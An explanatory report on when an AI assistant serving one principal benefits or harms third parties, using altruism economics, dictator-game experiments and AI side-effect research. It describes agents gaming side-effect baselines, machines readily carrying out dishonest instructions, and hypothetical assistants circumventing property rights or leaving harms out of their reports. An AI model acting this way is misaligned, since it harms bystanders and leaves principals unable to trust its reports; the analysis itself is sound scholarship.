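# When Aligning an AI to One Principal Benefits or Harms Third Parties

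## The question and the ideas it needs

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Much of that work considers one person and one AI system. But a system that serves one person usually affects other people too, and the person may care about some of them. Economists have developed a lot of theory about what happens when people act on preferences that include some concern for others. Most of it deals with families and markets, but much of it also applies to an AI that acts for somebody.

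Suppose a woman named Ana has an AI assistant that pays her bills, invests her savings, bargains when she buys or sells, and answers people who want something from her. Ana cares about her neighbour Ben, though less than she cares about herself. The assistant might send Ben money because Ana would want that, but it might also sell him her old car for the highest price he will pay. Ben did not choose the assistant and has no say over it. Should he be glad that Ana has it?

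### Principal and bystander

Ana is the principal, the person whose preferences the AI serves. The word comes from economics, where a principal hands a task to an agent. Ben is a bystander (or third party), meaning someone the AI's actions affect but whose preferences it does not serve.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) also call such people "bystanders" in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. One of their examples is a scheduling assistant that, without anyone meaning harm, keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the rest of the team can hardly arrange its own work. To see how often this happens, they simulated five-by-five grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user and left the bystander out of its objective. Then they measured how much the bystander's moves still determined what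 happened next, compared with when the assistant acted at random.

The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's powers and exact objective. Both extremes occurred when the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander in place for three steps. The bystander lost influence in 96% of layouts when the assistant worked out the user's goal and pursued it, and in 27% when the assistant tried to widen the user's control over future events. These are toy worlds, and the simulated bystanders never adapted to what the assistant did. Losing influence also differs from being worse off by one's own standards, which is the measure that matters for Ben. Still, the gap is good evidence that what happens to a bystander can depend heavily on what the assistant pursues, even when its powers stay the same.

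Other writers define the parties differently. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) counts people affected by a system among its possible principals, and points out that a system can be well aligned for one principal and misaligned for another. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) reports that Gabriel and Keeling work with four parties: the AI, the user, the developer and society. This report uses "principal" in its narrow sense and leaves the developer out until it reaches the question of limits.

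### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) name the two things that Ben and Ana might each want from the assistant. Direct alignment means that the AI pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and we can treat Ana as the operator here. Social alignment means that the AI pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects.

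They illustrate the difference with a man named Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system does this, but it also makes them more politically polarised. In one version, Mark finds this out and carries on. The system has done what he wanted, so direct alignment holds and social alignment fails. In another version, Mark is dismayed when he finds out. The same system with the same results now counts as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave it a goal narrower than the one he really had.

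The polarisation is an externality, an effect of one person's action on another that the actor neither pays for nor gets paid for. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes such effects as falling on people not directly involved in a transaction. CORE Econ, a free online economics textbook, gives second-hand smoke as an example of a bad externality and a neighbour's beautiful garden as an example of a good one. A bad externality is not always a reason to stop the action that causes it. When a company's AI improves its product and takes customers from a rival, the rival loses, but Korinek and Balwit note that most societies accept this as ordinary competition. On their account, social alignment requires weighing the costs to others properly, which may leave some of those costs in place.

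Mark's two versions also suggest why goodwill in the principal might close the gap between direct and social alignment. A directly aligned AI pursues whatever its operator wants. If the operator wants other people to do well, the AI has a reason to avoid losses to them, even without a separate rule protecting bystanders. Korinek and Balwit argue that if the operator were perfectly altruistic, counting everyone else's welfare as much as their own, direct alignment would deliver social alignment as well.

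They expect such operators to be rare. Most people care about others, to degrees ranging from a little to a great deal. They also warn that an altruist who is wrong about what others want would become a dictator. This danger depends on whether the altruist respects other people's own preferences.

In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's influence and the bystander's, weighted equally. They then looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant trained for the user alone had reduced the bystander's influence. The joint objective raised the bystander's influence in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the others. But the user earned significantly less reward, which in these worlds came from reaching goals. A principal who gave the bystander equal weight would accept that loss, but one who cared half as much might not,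 and the researchers found no obvious way to determine the right weights.

### Better off, efficient and fair

It helps to judge whether Ben gains or loses without weighing his gains against Ana's losses. Economists mostly use a test named after Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* explains that "better off" here means the person prefers the result, which need not mean having more money. This matters when people care about each other. If Ana gives Ben some money and is happier for it, the gift is a Pareto improvement even though she is now poorer.

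The sale of a car shows how wide a range of outcomes the test allows. Megan Martorana, in a 2007 column for the Richmond Fed, imagines a seller who values a used car at $10,000 and a buyer willing to pay $15,000. At $12,500 each gains $2,500, but any price between $10,000 and $15,000 leaves both better off than no sale. Suppose Ana is the seller, Ben is the buyer, and Ana's assistant does the bargaining. If Ana cared nothing for Ben, a very capable assistant would get her $14,999. Ben would agree, because he would still gain one dollar. He could not complain that the sale left him worse off, but nearly all of the gain would go to the side with the assistant.

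An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. An efficient outcome can still be very unequal. The same column gives the example of two friends who find a $100 bill on the street. Every way of dividing the full $100 between them is efficient, including giving it all to one friend, because any extra dollar for one must come from the other. In CORE Econ's example, a distribution of food that leaves some people stuffed and others starving is efficient as long as those who eat the food enjoy it even a little.

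An AI can bring about an efficient outcome and still hurt a bystander. A game from CORE Econ shows how. Two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between a toxic pesticide and a gentler method of pest control. If both use the pesticide, each gets 2. If both use the gentler method, each gets 3. If only Anil uses the pesticide, he gets 4 and Bala gets 1. The outcome where each gets 2 is inefficient, because both would prefer to get 3. The outcome where Anil gets 4 and Bala gets 1 is efficient, because any other outcome would leave one of them worse off. If both farmers are using the pesticide and an AI that serves Anil talks Bala into giving it up, the outcome becomes efficient, but Bala loses half of what he had. A useful test for a bystander is whether the change was a Pareto improvement on the starting point, though the result can depend on which starting point is chosen.

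Because the test rests on preferences, it also counts how people feel about others' fortunes. According to the Richmond Fed column, the economist Martin Feldstein describes a familiar complaint that a person whose own income has not changed may still suffer from living in a more unequal world. Feldstein rejects this as an objection to the Pareto test and would rather worry about poverty. But if Ben minds Ana getting richer, then on a strict reading of the definition, her gain alone makes him worse off. It therefore helps to separate private utility from overall utility. A person's private utility is how well their own life goes by their own preferences, leaving out any concern for others. Their overall utility is their private utility plus whatever they gain or lose from how others fare. In the car sale, Ben's private utility rises by one dollar, but his overall utility may still fall if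 he resents the deal.

Whether a division is fair is a separate question from who gains or loses. CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game* returns to the $100 bill with two friends, An and Bai. An picks it up, offers Bai one cent and keeps the rest. That looks outrageous until we learn that An has just lost her job and her home while Bai is well off. People may also judge a division by how it came about. An even split would look unfair if Bai had got it by threatening An. Pareto comparisons ignore these considerations, so they cannot by themselves show whether Ben got what he deserved.

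### Ana and Ben in numbers

One small example can carry most of the argument. Ana has 80 and Ben has 20, in whatever units of money seem natural. After the assistant has acted, Ana ends up with x_A and Ben with x_B. Ana's overall utility is

ln(x_A) + α ln(x_B).

This is a utility function, a formula that assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes Ana prefers. The term ln(x_A) is her private utility and ln(x_B) is Ben's. For now, Ben cares only about what he has, so his overall utility is also ln(x_B).

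The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, which reflects the idea that each extra unit matters less the more a person has. Going from 20 to 21 units adds about 0.049 to a person's private utility, while going from 80 to 81 adds about 0.012, roughly a quarter as much. Doubling the amount always adds about 0.69, whether from 10 to 20 or from 40 to 80.

Ana's weight of concern for Ben, α, is how much his utility counts for her relative to her own. At α = 0 she is indifferent to him, at α = 0.5 his utility counts half as much as hers, and at α = 1 it counts equally. As CORE Econ points out about a similar pair of people, altruism does not require caring about the other person as much as about yourself, so any α above zero makes Ana altruistic.

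A logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero, so even a tiny α stops Ana in this example from leaving Ben with nothing. Real people with faint goodwill often leave strangers with nothing. The logarithm is a convenient assumption about how money matters, so the example doesn't show that slight concern protects bystanders from ruin.

We also assume that the assistant does exactly what Ana prefers. Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into working out the principal's goals, conveying them to the AI, and having the AI turn them into the right actions. Any of these steps can fail. In another of their examples, Ted wants a hiring system free of racial bias and removes race from its training data, but the system infers race from names, addresses and schools and still makes biased decisions. Such failures matter a great deal in practice, but including them here would make it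 harder to tell why Ben loses. If the assistant carries out Ana's wishes perfectly and Ben still loses, the cause must lie in her preferences or in their situation.

The first test is to identify the baseline, the situation against which Ben compares the result. The second is to estimate how strong Ana's goodwill is and whether it respects what Ben himself wants. The next questions are what changes when the concern is mutual, how Ben will respond to an assistant he knows to be generous, and what happens to people whom other principals affect or whom nobody cares about. All of these tests have to come before any conclusion about what limits the AI needs.

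## Set the baseline and test whether the principal would give or take

Whether Ben has gained depends on the baseline. Suppose Ana's assistant has been at work for a year, in which Ana has gone from 80 to 136 and Ben from 20 to 24. It was a good year for trade, though, and Ben would have reached 27 if the assistant had not outbid him for a market stall.

Ben has 4 more than he started with, but 3 less than he would have had if Ana had never had the assistant. If a fair share means half of everything the two of them gained, he should have 50 and is 26 short. He might also ask whether he would have agreed to all this in advance. He probably would have agreed if he had expected to stay at 20 without the assistant, but he would have refused if he had known about the good year.

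### Four baselines

Philosophers disagree about whether being harmed means being worse off than before or than one would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the counterfactual view that an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off had it not happened. By that test, the assistant harmed Ben. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the comparison with the past, which few philosophers take seriously. By that comparison alone, Ben has suffered no harm.

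Both tests have awkward cases. If Ben's trade had collapsed because a road closed, comparing his situation before and after would blame the assistant for a loss it did not cause. If another neighbour's assistant would have outbid Ben for the stall anyway, Ana's assistant did him no harm under the counterfactual test, even though it got the stall. Once many people have assistants, each assistant may often have this excuse while Ben still has no stall.

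AI researchers met the same problem when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the world has moved from a baseline. They show that the obvious baselines create bad incentives. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, eaten sushi counts as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. In another, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the baseline is the world in which the agent did nothing, the intact vase counts as a side effect, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

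Ben could face versions of both problems. An assistant that had to keep him at the 20 he started with would have a reason to stop him from staking his savings on a new business. One that had saved his shop from a fire could later ruin him and still leave him no worse off than if it had never existed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also forecast the results of each, because otherwise the agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty, since the broken vase would be part of the baseline by the time it broke. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the same faults in the two simpler baselines, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the act-by-act comparison for agents meant to behave altruistically.

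Someone judging Ana's assistant could likewise assess each act separately, include its delayed effects and add up the results. But under this rule, doing nothing never counts against the assistant. If it makes Ana rich and leaves Ben where he was, it has done nothing wrong by this rule, though Ben may still think he deserved a share.

*Exploitation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2001), describes a lost hiker in the desert who can get water only by paying a seller $1,000 for one bottle. Buying it leaves the hiker better off than no sale would, but worse off than a fair sale would. Likewise, when Ben buys Ana's car for $14,999, he gains $1 but is $2,499 worse off than if they had split the gain evenly.

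An even split is only one idea of fairness, and in the desert it has the strange result that the hiker should pay more than $1,000, because the hiker values staying alive at far more than that and so already gets most of the gain. John Locke, as the encyclopedia recounts, took the going market price as the just one, so a merchant could not justly charge a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) found in telephone surveys that people accept a price rise when a firm's profits are under threat, but think it unfair when the firm is exploiting a shift in demand.

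These opinions also change with experience. Herz and Taubinsky (2018) reported that buyers used to high prices are more likely than others to see high prices as fair. People who deal with hard-bargaining assistants for long enough may likewise come to accept the assistants' terms as normal, and an assessor who relies on what bystanders call fair would then miss the loss.

Relying on consent lets Ben decide for himself what is good enough, but it doesn't avoid these disputes, because what he agrees to depends on what he will have if he refuses. A hiker dying of thirst, for example, will agree to almost any price for water. Korinek and Balwit count an effect as an externality only if the people affected did not agree to it. They include cases where a system manipulates consumers into buying things on false pretexts, so consent obtained by deceit does not count. An assessor who uses consent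 therefore has to ask what Ben would accept if he knew where refusal would leave him, and that requires working out what would happen without the assistant.

The world without the assistant is the best starting baseline, because comparing Ben's outcome with it isolates what the assistant did. When the assistant bargains with Ben directly, it is also worth comparing his outcome with his fair share. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can return to the starting point, with Ana at 80 and Ben at 20, and assume that Ben would stay at 20 without the assistant. His present holdings and the world without the assistant then give the same baseline.

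### When Ana gives and when she would take

In the simplest version of the economist Gary Becker's voluntary transfer model, from *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974), two people each start with some money, and one of them cares about the other. The altruist may give some of their money to the other person. As Pollak explains in *Family Bargaining with Altruism* (2022), Becker rules out bargaining, threats and commitments, so the recipient cannot turn down a gift in the hope of a bigger one.

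Ana is the altruist here. Suppose for a moment that she could divide the whole 100 between herself and Ben as she liked. When a person has x, a small extra amount adds 1/x per unit to ln(x). Moving a unit from Ana to Ben therefore costs her about 1/x_A in private utility, and she values his gain at α/x_B. Her ideal division is the one where these are equal:

1/x_A = α/x_B, which means x_B = αx_A.

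Since x_A and x_B add up to the total, she wants Ben to get α/(1 + α) of it. Pollak describes altruists directly by this share, the fraction they would give away if they could dictate the division.

At α = 0.5, Ana's preferred share for Ben is a third, or 33.3. Ben has 20, so she gives him 13.3. At α = 1 she gives him 30 and they end up equal. But at α = 0.1 her preferred share for him is 9.1, less than he already has. She gives him nothing, and would take 10.9 from him if she could.

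Ana is content with things as they are when α equals Ben's wealth divided by hers, which here is 20/80, or 0.25. This is the dividing line between giving and taking, so whether she gives depends on how much poorer Ben is as well as on how much she cares about him. If her α were 0.1, she would give to a neighbour who had less than a tenth of her wealth. As Friedman explains in *The Economics of Altruism*, altruists give nothing if a dollar is worth more to them when they spend it on themselves.

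Above the dividing line, it hardly matters who holds the money beforehand. Suppose α = 0.5 and a tax moves 5 units from Ana to Ben before she decides. She gives 8.3 instead of 13.3, and Ben still ends up with 33.3. If a trick moves 5 units from Ben to Ana instead, she gives 18.3 and he still ends up with 33.3. Becker concludes that an active giver would not change anyone's consumption even if she had dictatorial power. If an assistant took Ben's money for such a principal, she would want it returned.

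Ana and Ben also share each other's gains and losses. If a fire costs Ben 10, the total falls to 90 and he ends up with 30, so he bears only a third of the loss. If the assistant loses 30 of Ana's money on the stock market, Ben ends up with 23.3. At α = 0.1, Ana gives him nothing with or without these losses.

People may often fall below the line, even within families. Pollak cites a study of American data by Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, who found that gifts do not link parents and children closely enough for this kind of offsetting to work. Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, reports a less direct argument by Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell. Marriage connects families to each other, so if all parents were active givers, almost any small redistribution by the government would set off a chain of adjusted gifts that cancelled it. Bernheim and Bagwell found this implausible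 and suggested that the chain has many breaks. If many parents are not active givers towards their own children, an assessor should not assume that Ana is an active giver towards a neighbour.

### What a ban on taking does

At α = 0.1, Ana cares too little about Ben to refrain from taking his money, but the model allows only gifts. Bergstrom states this assumption for models of family dynasties, in which parents may leave an inheritance but may not sell their descendants' future labour to pay for their own consumption. When taking is banned, Ben ends up with 20 or Ana's preferred share for him, whichever is larger, so transfers cannot leave him with less than 20 however little she cares about him.

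This assumption is natural for human altruists, because most people can't easily get at a neighbour's savings and the law punishes those who try. It would fail for an AI able to get round property rights. The assistant might break into Ben's accounts, find a gap in a contract he has signed, or persuade officials to change a rule in Ana's favour. Ben would then get only Ana's preferred share, which is 9.1 at α = 0.1 and about 1 at α = 0.01. This is an inference from the model, which was built for people. If it is right, the same mild goodwill could leave Ben untouched when the assistant is weak and take half of what he has when it is strong.

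Ana may also think that stealing is wrong, and the formula leaves this out. An assistant that served all her preferences would respect her scruples. But scruples about theft may not extend to contract gaps and rule changes, which are legal.

### What growth does

A good assistant should make Ana richer, and that can lead her to give to Ben. If α = 0.1 and Ben has 20, she starts giving only when her wealth passes 200. Until then Ben gets nothing, even if her wealth has more than doubled. At 300 she gives him 9.1.

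Once she has started giving, her gifts grow faster than her wealth. At α = 0.5, doubling her wealth from 80 to 160 triples her gift, from 13.3 to 40. Becker predicts this pattern and cites American tax data from 1962 that fit it. Across income groups, giving was 1.3% higher for each extra 1% of income among people with incomes below $25,000, and 3.1% higher among those with incomes between $100,000 and $200,000. He warns that the figures cover only gifts claimed as tax deductions. Those gifts went to institutions, so the figures are weak evidence about gifts to neighbours.

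Now suppose the AI doubles the total to 200 and Ana divides all of it. Ben gains if her preferred share for him is more than a tenth, which requires α above 1/9, or about 0.11. At α = 0.1, Ben drops from 20 to 18.2 even though the total has doubled. The table shows Ben's final amount in each case, assuming that all the growth goes to Ana before she makes any gifts.

| α | Total 100, Ana divides everything | Total 100, taking banned | Total 200, Ana divides everything | Total 200, taking banned |
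|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 20 | 9.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 20 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The ban makes a difference only in the top two rows, and with enough growth it would stop mattering there too. If the total grew tenfold, any α above 1/49 would leave Ben better off than he is now. But it would be rash to count on this, because it depends on the logarithm, which makes Ana want Ben to have the same fraction of the total however rich she gets. And if the assistant learns to get round property rights before it makes anyone much richer, Ben falls to 9.1 first and has to wait for the growth.

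### Harm as a side effect

Ben can end up worse off even if no one takes his money. Suppose the assistant could rent out Ana's garden for parties, which would earn her money but drive customers away from Ben's café next door. Would Ana want the assistant to do this?

If she is already giving to Ben, she will count a one-unit loss to him as much as a one-unit loss to herself, even if she gives his utility only half the weight of her own. At α = 0.5, she has 66.7 after her gift and he has 33.3. Another unit is then worth 0.015 to her whether she has it (1/66.7) or he does (0.5/33.3). Becker proves more generally that an active giver goes ahead with an action only if it raises the total value of what everyone in the group consumes.

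Suppose the parties would earn Ana 10 and cost Ben 6. The total rises to 104, so she goes ahead, and her gift rises from 13.3 to 20.7. Ben ends up with 34.7, slightly more than before, even though the parties hurt his business. If they would earn her 6 and cost him 10, she refuses. Becker's own example is a husband who likes to read in bed at night. He reads only if he values the reading more than his wife's lost sleep, and he then more than compensates her.

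The result holds only for harms that money can compensate, which excludes the worst ones. It also requires that Ana would still be giving to Ben afterwards. She would turn down a project that brought Ben 30 and cost her 29, even though it would raise the total by 1, because Ben would have far more than she wants him to have and she could not take the excess back.

With α = 0.1 and no giving, Ana has 80 and Ben has 20. She values an extra unit for herself at 1/80, or 0.0125, and a unit of Ben's at only 0.1/20, or 0.005. She therefore accepts small harms to Ben as long as he loses no more than 2.5 units for each unit she gains. This limit holds only for small harms because his losses matter more to her as he gets poorer. If he lost 2 units for each unit she gained, she would stop when he had about 16.4. The limit of 2.5 is the dividing line of 0.25 divided by her actual α, so at α = 0.01 the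 limit would be 25.

A ban on taking doesn't help Ben here unless the law also covers the side effect. Ana may not move one unit from his account to hers, but she may do something that costs him 2.4 units and earns her 1. She would stop being so wasteful if she could take freely. She would first take 10.9 units from him, leaving her with 90.9 and him with 9.1. She would then again value a unit equally whether she or Ben had it, so she would approve only projects that raised the total. The results would be efficient, but Ben would have less than half of what he started with.

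Her mild concern can also benefit Ben. She would give up 1 to bring him more than 2.5. An assistant that was good at finding favours that would take her little effort, such as telling him about a grant he could apply for, might help him a lot, even though she would never send him money.

### Signs that tell the cases apart

The best evidence that Ana counts Ben's losses like her own is that she already gives him money to spend as he likes, and gives enough that she could cut back. But people also give to win approval, so a gift alone is not enough evidence. Becker's model predicts more specifically that her gift will offset part of any change in Ben's income. At α = 0.5, she should give him 2 units less if he gets 3 from elsewhere, and 2 more if he loses 3. If she sends the same sum every year whatever happens to him, an assessor should not expect her to treat his losses as hers.

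If the logarithm is roughly right, α is at most the bystander's wealth divided by the principal's when she gives the bystander nothing. That limit is 0.25 for a bystander with a quarter of her wealth and 0.01 for one with a hundredth, so the poorer the people she gives nothing to, the less her goodwill protects them.

An assessor can also check the assistant's record for projects it turned down because they would have cost bystanders more than Ana stood to gain, and for payments to people its projects hurt. If it regularly goes ahead with projects that cost others twice what Ana earns, and pays them nothing, she is below the dividing line.

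The assessor still has to find out what keeps Ben's 20 safe. If Ana is an active giver, her own preferences do. If she is not, a law that someone enforces against the assistant could be protecting it, or the assistant may just not know yet how to get at his money. In that last case, the assessor will have to repeat the test on each more capable version.

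## Estimate how much the principal cares

Whether Ben gains from Ana's assistant can depend on whether her α is 0.1 or 0.5, and she probably couldn't state the number. An assessor has to infer it from her choices when helping Ben means giving something up.

A windfall is the simplest case. Suppose Ana finds some money and thinks only about how to divide it between Ben and herself. Her preferred share for him is still α/(1 + α), so if she gives him a share s, then

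α = s/(1 − s).

Giving away 20% implies an α of 0.25, and giving half implies 1.

The answer changes if she also considers what they already have. Suppose she finds 10 and gives Ben 5. If she was thinking only of the 10, her α is 1. If she was thinking of everything they own, she chose 85 for herself and 25 for him, so her α is 25/85, or about 0.29. The assessor can't tell from the gift alone which α is right.

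In experiments, people probably think mostly about the money they are given. If two students have 1,000 each and one receives another 10, a recipient who counted all her money would share some of the 10 only if her α were above 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. Many students in this position do share, and it is hard to believe that they all care about a stranger almost as much as about themselves.

The value of α also depends on how we write the utility functions. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) points out that many utility functions describe the same preferences, and that switching between them changes what an altruist with a given α will do. If we wrote Ben's private utility as 10 ln(x_B), he would make the same choices as before, but Ana's α would have to be a tenth as large to produce the same gifts. So an α of 0.25 is meaningful only once we agree to measure both people's utility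 with the same logarithm.

Dziewulski and Woźny compare people without using such a number. They call one person more altruistic than another if the person affected always likes the first one's choices at least as much as the second's, whatever the options are and whatever the affected person wants. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that, for any two options, if the less altruistic person would choose the one Ben prefers, the more altruistic person would too. Raising α in Ana's formula makes her more altruistic in this sense. Their definition of being altruistic at all is much weaker. It requires only that when Ana's own tastes and Ben's agree, she does what they both prefer, and even a tiny α is enough for that.

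### What people give to strangers

Laboratory experiments usually measure generosity with the dictator game. One person, the dictator, gets some money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports that in most of these experiments more than 60% of dictators give something and the average gift is roughly 20% of the money. That would put the average α near 0.25.

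In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and a stranger, and varied how much a token was worth to each. The share students gave away changed with these values, whereas the log formula implies it would stay the same. They gave 23% when a token was worth the same to both, 37% when it was worth four times as much to the stranger, and 8.5% when it was worth four times as much to themselves. Those shares imply an α of 0.30, 0.59 and 0.09. Only one of the five sessions included the two fourfold differences, but giving still ranged from about 20% to 32% across the less extreme values that everyone saw.

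People also differ widely around these averages. About 23% of the students always kept everything. Another 14% always made the two payoffs equal, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get more out of them. After Andreoni and Miller matched everyone else to the nearest of these patterns, they classed 47% as selfish, 30% as equalisers and 22% as people who maximise the total. In two smaller repetitions, with 78 and 58 people, most participants fell into the unselfish groups, so the proportions seem to vary a lot between populations.

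Suppose a dictator has 40 tokens, each worth one point to the dictator if kept and four to a stranger if given away. An equaliser gives 8, so both people get 32 points. A maximiser gives all 40, so the stranger gets 160. If the values are reversed, the equaliser gives 32 tokens and both people again get 32 points, while the maximiser gives nothing. The stranger is better off with the maximiser in the first case and with the equaliser in the second, so by Dziewulski and Woźny's definition neither is more altruistic than the other. This matters for Ana's assistant because a capable assistant will often find ways to help Ben that take little from Ana. An assessor who has only seen her make gifts that took a lot from her could badly misjudge what she would want the assistant to do in those cases.

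Some people would pay to make someone else poorer. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many points each person held and let the dictator choose what a point was worth, up to 10 cents. A dictator with 10 points facing a stranger with 130 could set the value at 10 cents, giving them $1 and $13, or cut it to 6 cents, giving them $0.60 and $7.80. They conclude that 23% of the subjects had preferences under which more money for both is not always better. For such people α is sometimes negative, and an assistant that served them faithfully would look for ways to make others worse off.

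### When taking is an option

List changed the dictator game by letting dictators take money as well as give it. Everyone started with $5, and the dictators got $5 more. In the ordinary version, dictators could give away up to $5. In two others, they could also take money, $1 in one and up to $5 in the other. In the last version, both people first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. The last column of this table applies the log formula to the average outcome, counting the pair's full $15.

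| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average gift | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | 0.73 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | 0.55 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | 0.20 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | 0.36 |

Some of the fall in α may come from dictators who gave nothing in the first version but would have taken money if they could. But that can't explain why so few people gave in the later versions. If α were fixed, anyone whose favourite choice was to give $1 would still have given it, because that option was still available.

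List thinks the available options change which behaviour seems decent. In the ordinary game, an experimenter hands the dictator $5 and asks whether they would like to share it, and giving nothing is the meanest thing they can do. When the dictator can also take $5 from the other player, giving nothing looks restrained. Nicholas Bardsley had already found that people are less willing to give when they can also take, in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

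Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of 131 papers and found no significant effect of a taking option. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reexamined the same material and found his results robust, with the important exception of the taking option. In their analysis, it reduces giving by a substantial and statistically significant amount.

Ana's past generosity is therefore a poor guide to what she will want once she has the assistant. She formed her habits when she had few ways to profit at Ben's expense. If the assistant shows her ten legal ways to do it, leaving him alone may begin to feel like a favour, and she may stop sending him money even if she turns down all ten. If the assistant decides without showing her the options, it has to guess how she feels about taking from him, and her gifts are little evidence of that. Both points are inferences from small games between students,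 but the effect in those games was very large.

The version with earned money is more encouraging for Ben. About two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. Other experimenters kept the possible final payoffs the same and varied how much the dictator had to take to reach them. Recipients tended to end up with more when the dictator had to take more, so people seem to dislike the act of taking as well as its result. Ana may well dislike taking Ben's savings, but it's less clear that she would feel the same about a contract he hasn't signed yet or a market stall that neither of them owns.

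### When the harm is out of sight

People also behave less generously when they can avoid finding out whom they hurt. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber gave dictators a choice between two options. In Larson and Capra's (2009) repetition of the experiment, reported in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, option A pays the dictator $6 and the other person $1, and option B pays each of them $5. When everyone could see the payoffs, 74% of the dictators in the original experiment chose B.

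In the second version, a coin toss had already decided whether the other person's payoffs were as above or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. The dictators could click a button to find out for free, but about half didn't. Among those whose interests conflicted with the other person's, only 37% chose the fair option.

With the log formula, and counting only the money in the game, a dictator who knows the payoffs should choose B if

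ln 5 + α ln 5 > ln 6 + α ln 1,

which is true for any α above about 0.11. Anyone above that figure should also click, because the information is free and might change their choice. If 74% of people are above it, then at least 74% should have looked and gone on to choose B when it was the fair option. So for many people the weight they give to others depends on having the consequences put in front of them.

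Larson and Capra suspected that the click might be deterring people, since it took some effort and delayed the payment. They ran the experiment on paper with 54 students, half of them dictators. Each dictator had to open one of two folders, whether they wanted to know or not. The share making the fair choice fell from 78% to 22%, and every dictator who chose ignorance took the $6. These groups were tiny, and later work suggests a smaller effect. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% of people avoided the information and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with when everyone received it. They also found evidence that people avoid knowing partly to keep thinking well of themselves.

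An AI assistant makes this kind of ignorance easy, because Ana doesn't have to avoid clicking on anything. The assistant reports that it saved her 400 this month without mentioning that half of it came from a supplier who couldn't afford to lose her business. Since the assistant may make thousands of small decisions for her, it has to leave almost all of their effects out of its reports. The assessor should therefore ask what Ana chooses when she sees the effects on Ben and what she chooses when she doesn't. The assessor should expect the assistant to act mostly on the second set of choices unless its developers design it to act on the first.

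### What people ask machines to do

Experiments on delegation come closer to Ana's situation, and two of the best known seem to conflict. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people tasks in which they could profit by cheating, such as reporting die rolls. Some people reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing rules for it, choosing its training data, or giving it a goal that specified how much to prioritize profit over honesty. According to Scientific American, about 5% of those who reported the numbers themselves were dishonest, compared with 88% of those who gave the machine a goal.

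An earlier version of the work, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, emphasizes how people gave their instructions. People asked for cheating more often when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it what to do. This was true whether they had chosen to delegate or had to, so the increase didn't come only from dishonest people being keener to use machines. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* adds that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

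Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found nearly the opposite in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). Their participants faced social dilemmas, in which each person does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Participants who programmed a self-driving car to make the choices cooperated more than those who made the choices themselves as if driving. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch said the team had expected people to become more selfish when a machine represented them, as earlier work with human go-betweens had suggested.

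The two results can be reconciled. De Melo and his colleagues explain theirs by saying that programming a machine makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent. Their participants also had to decide explicitly whether the car would cooperate. The people who set a goal in the other study never had to tell the machine to lie, because they could ask for profit and let the machine work out how to get it. So it may matter a great deal whether principals have to say how the machine should treat other people, or only what they want to get.

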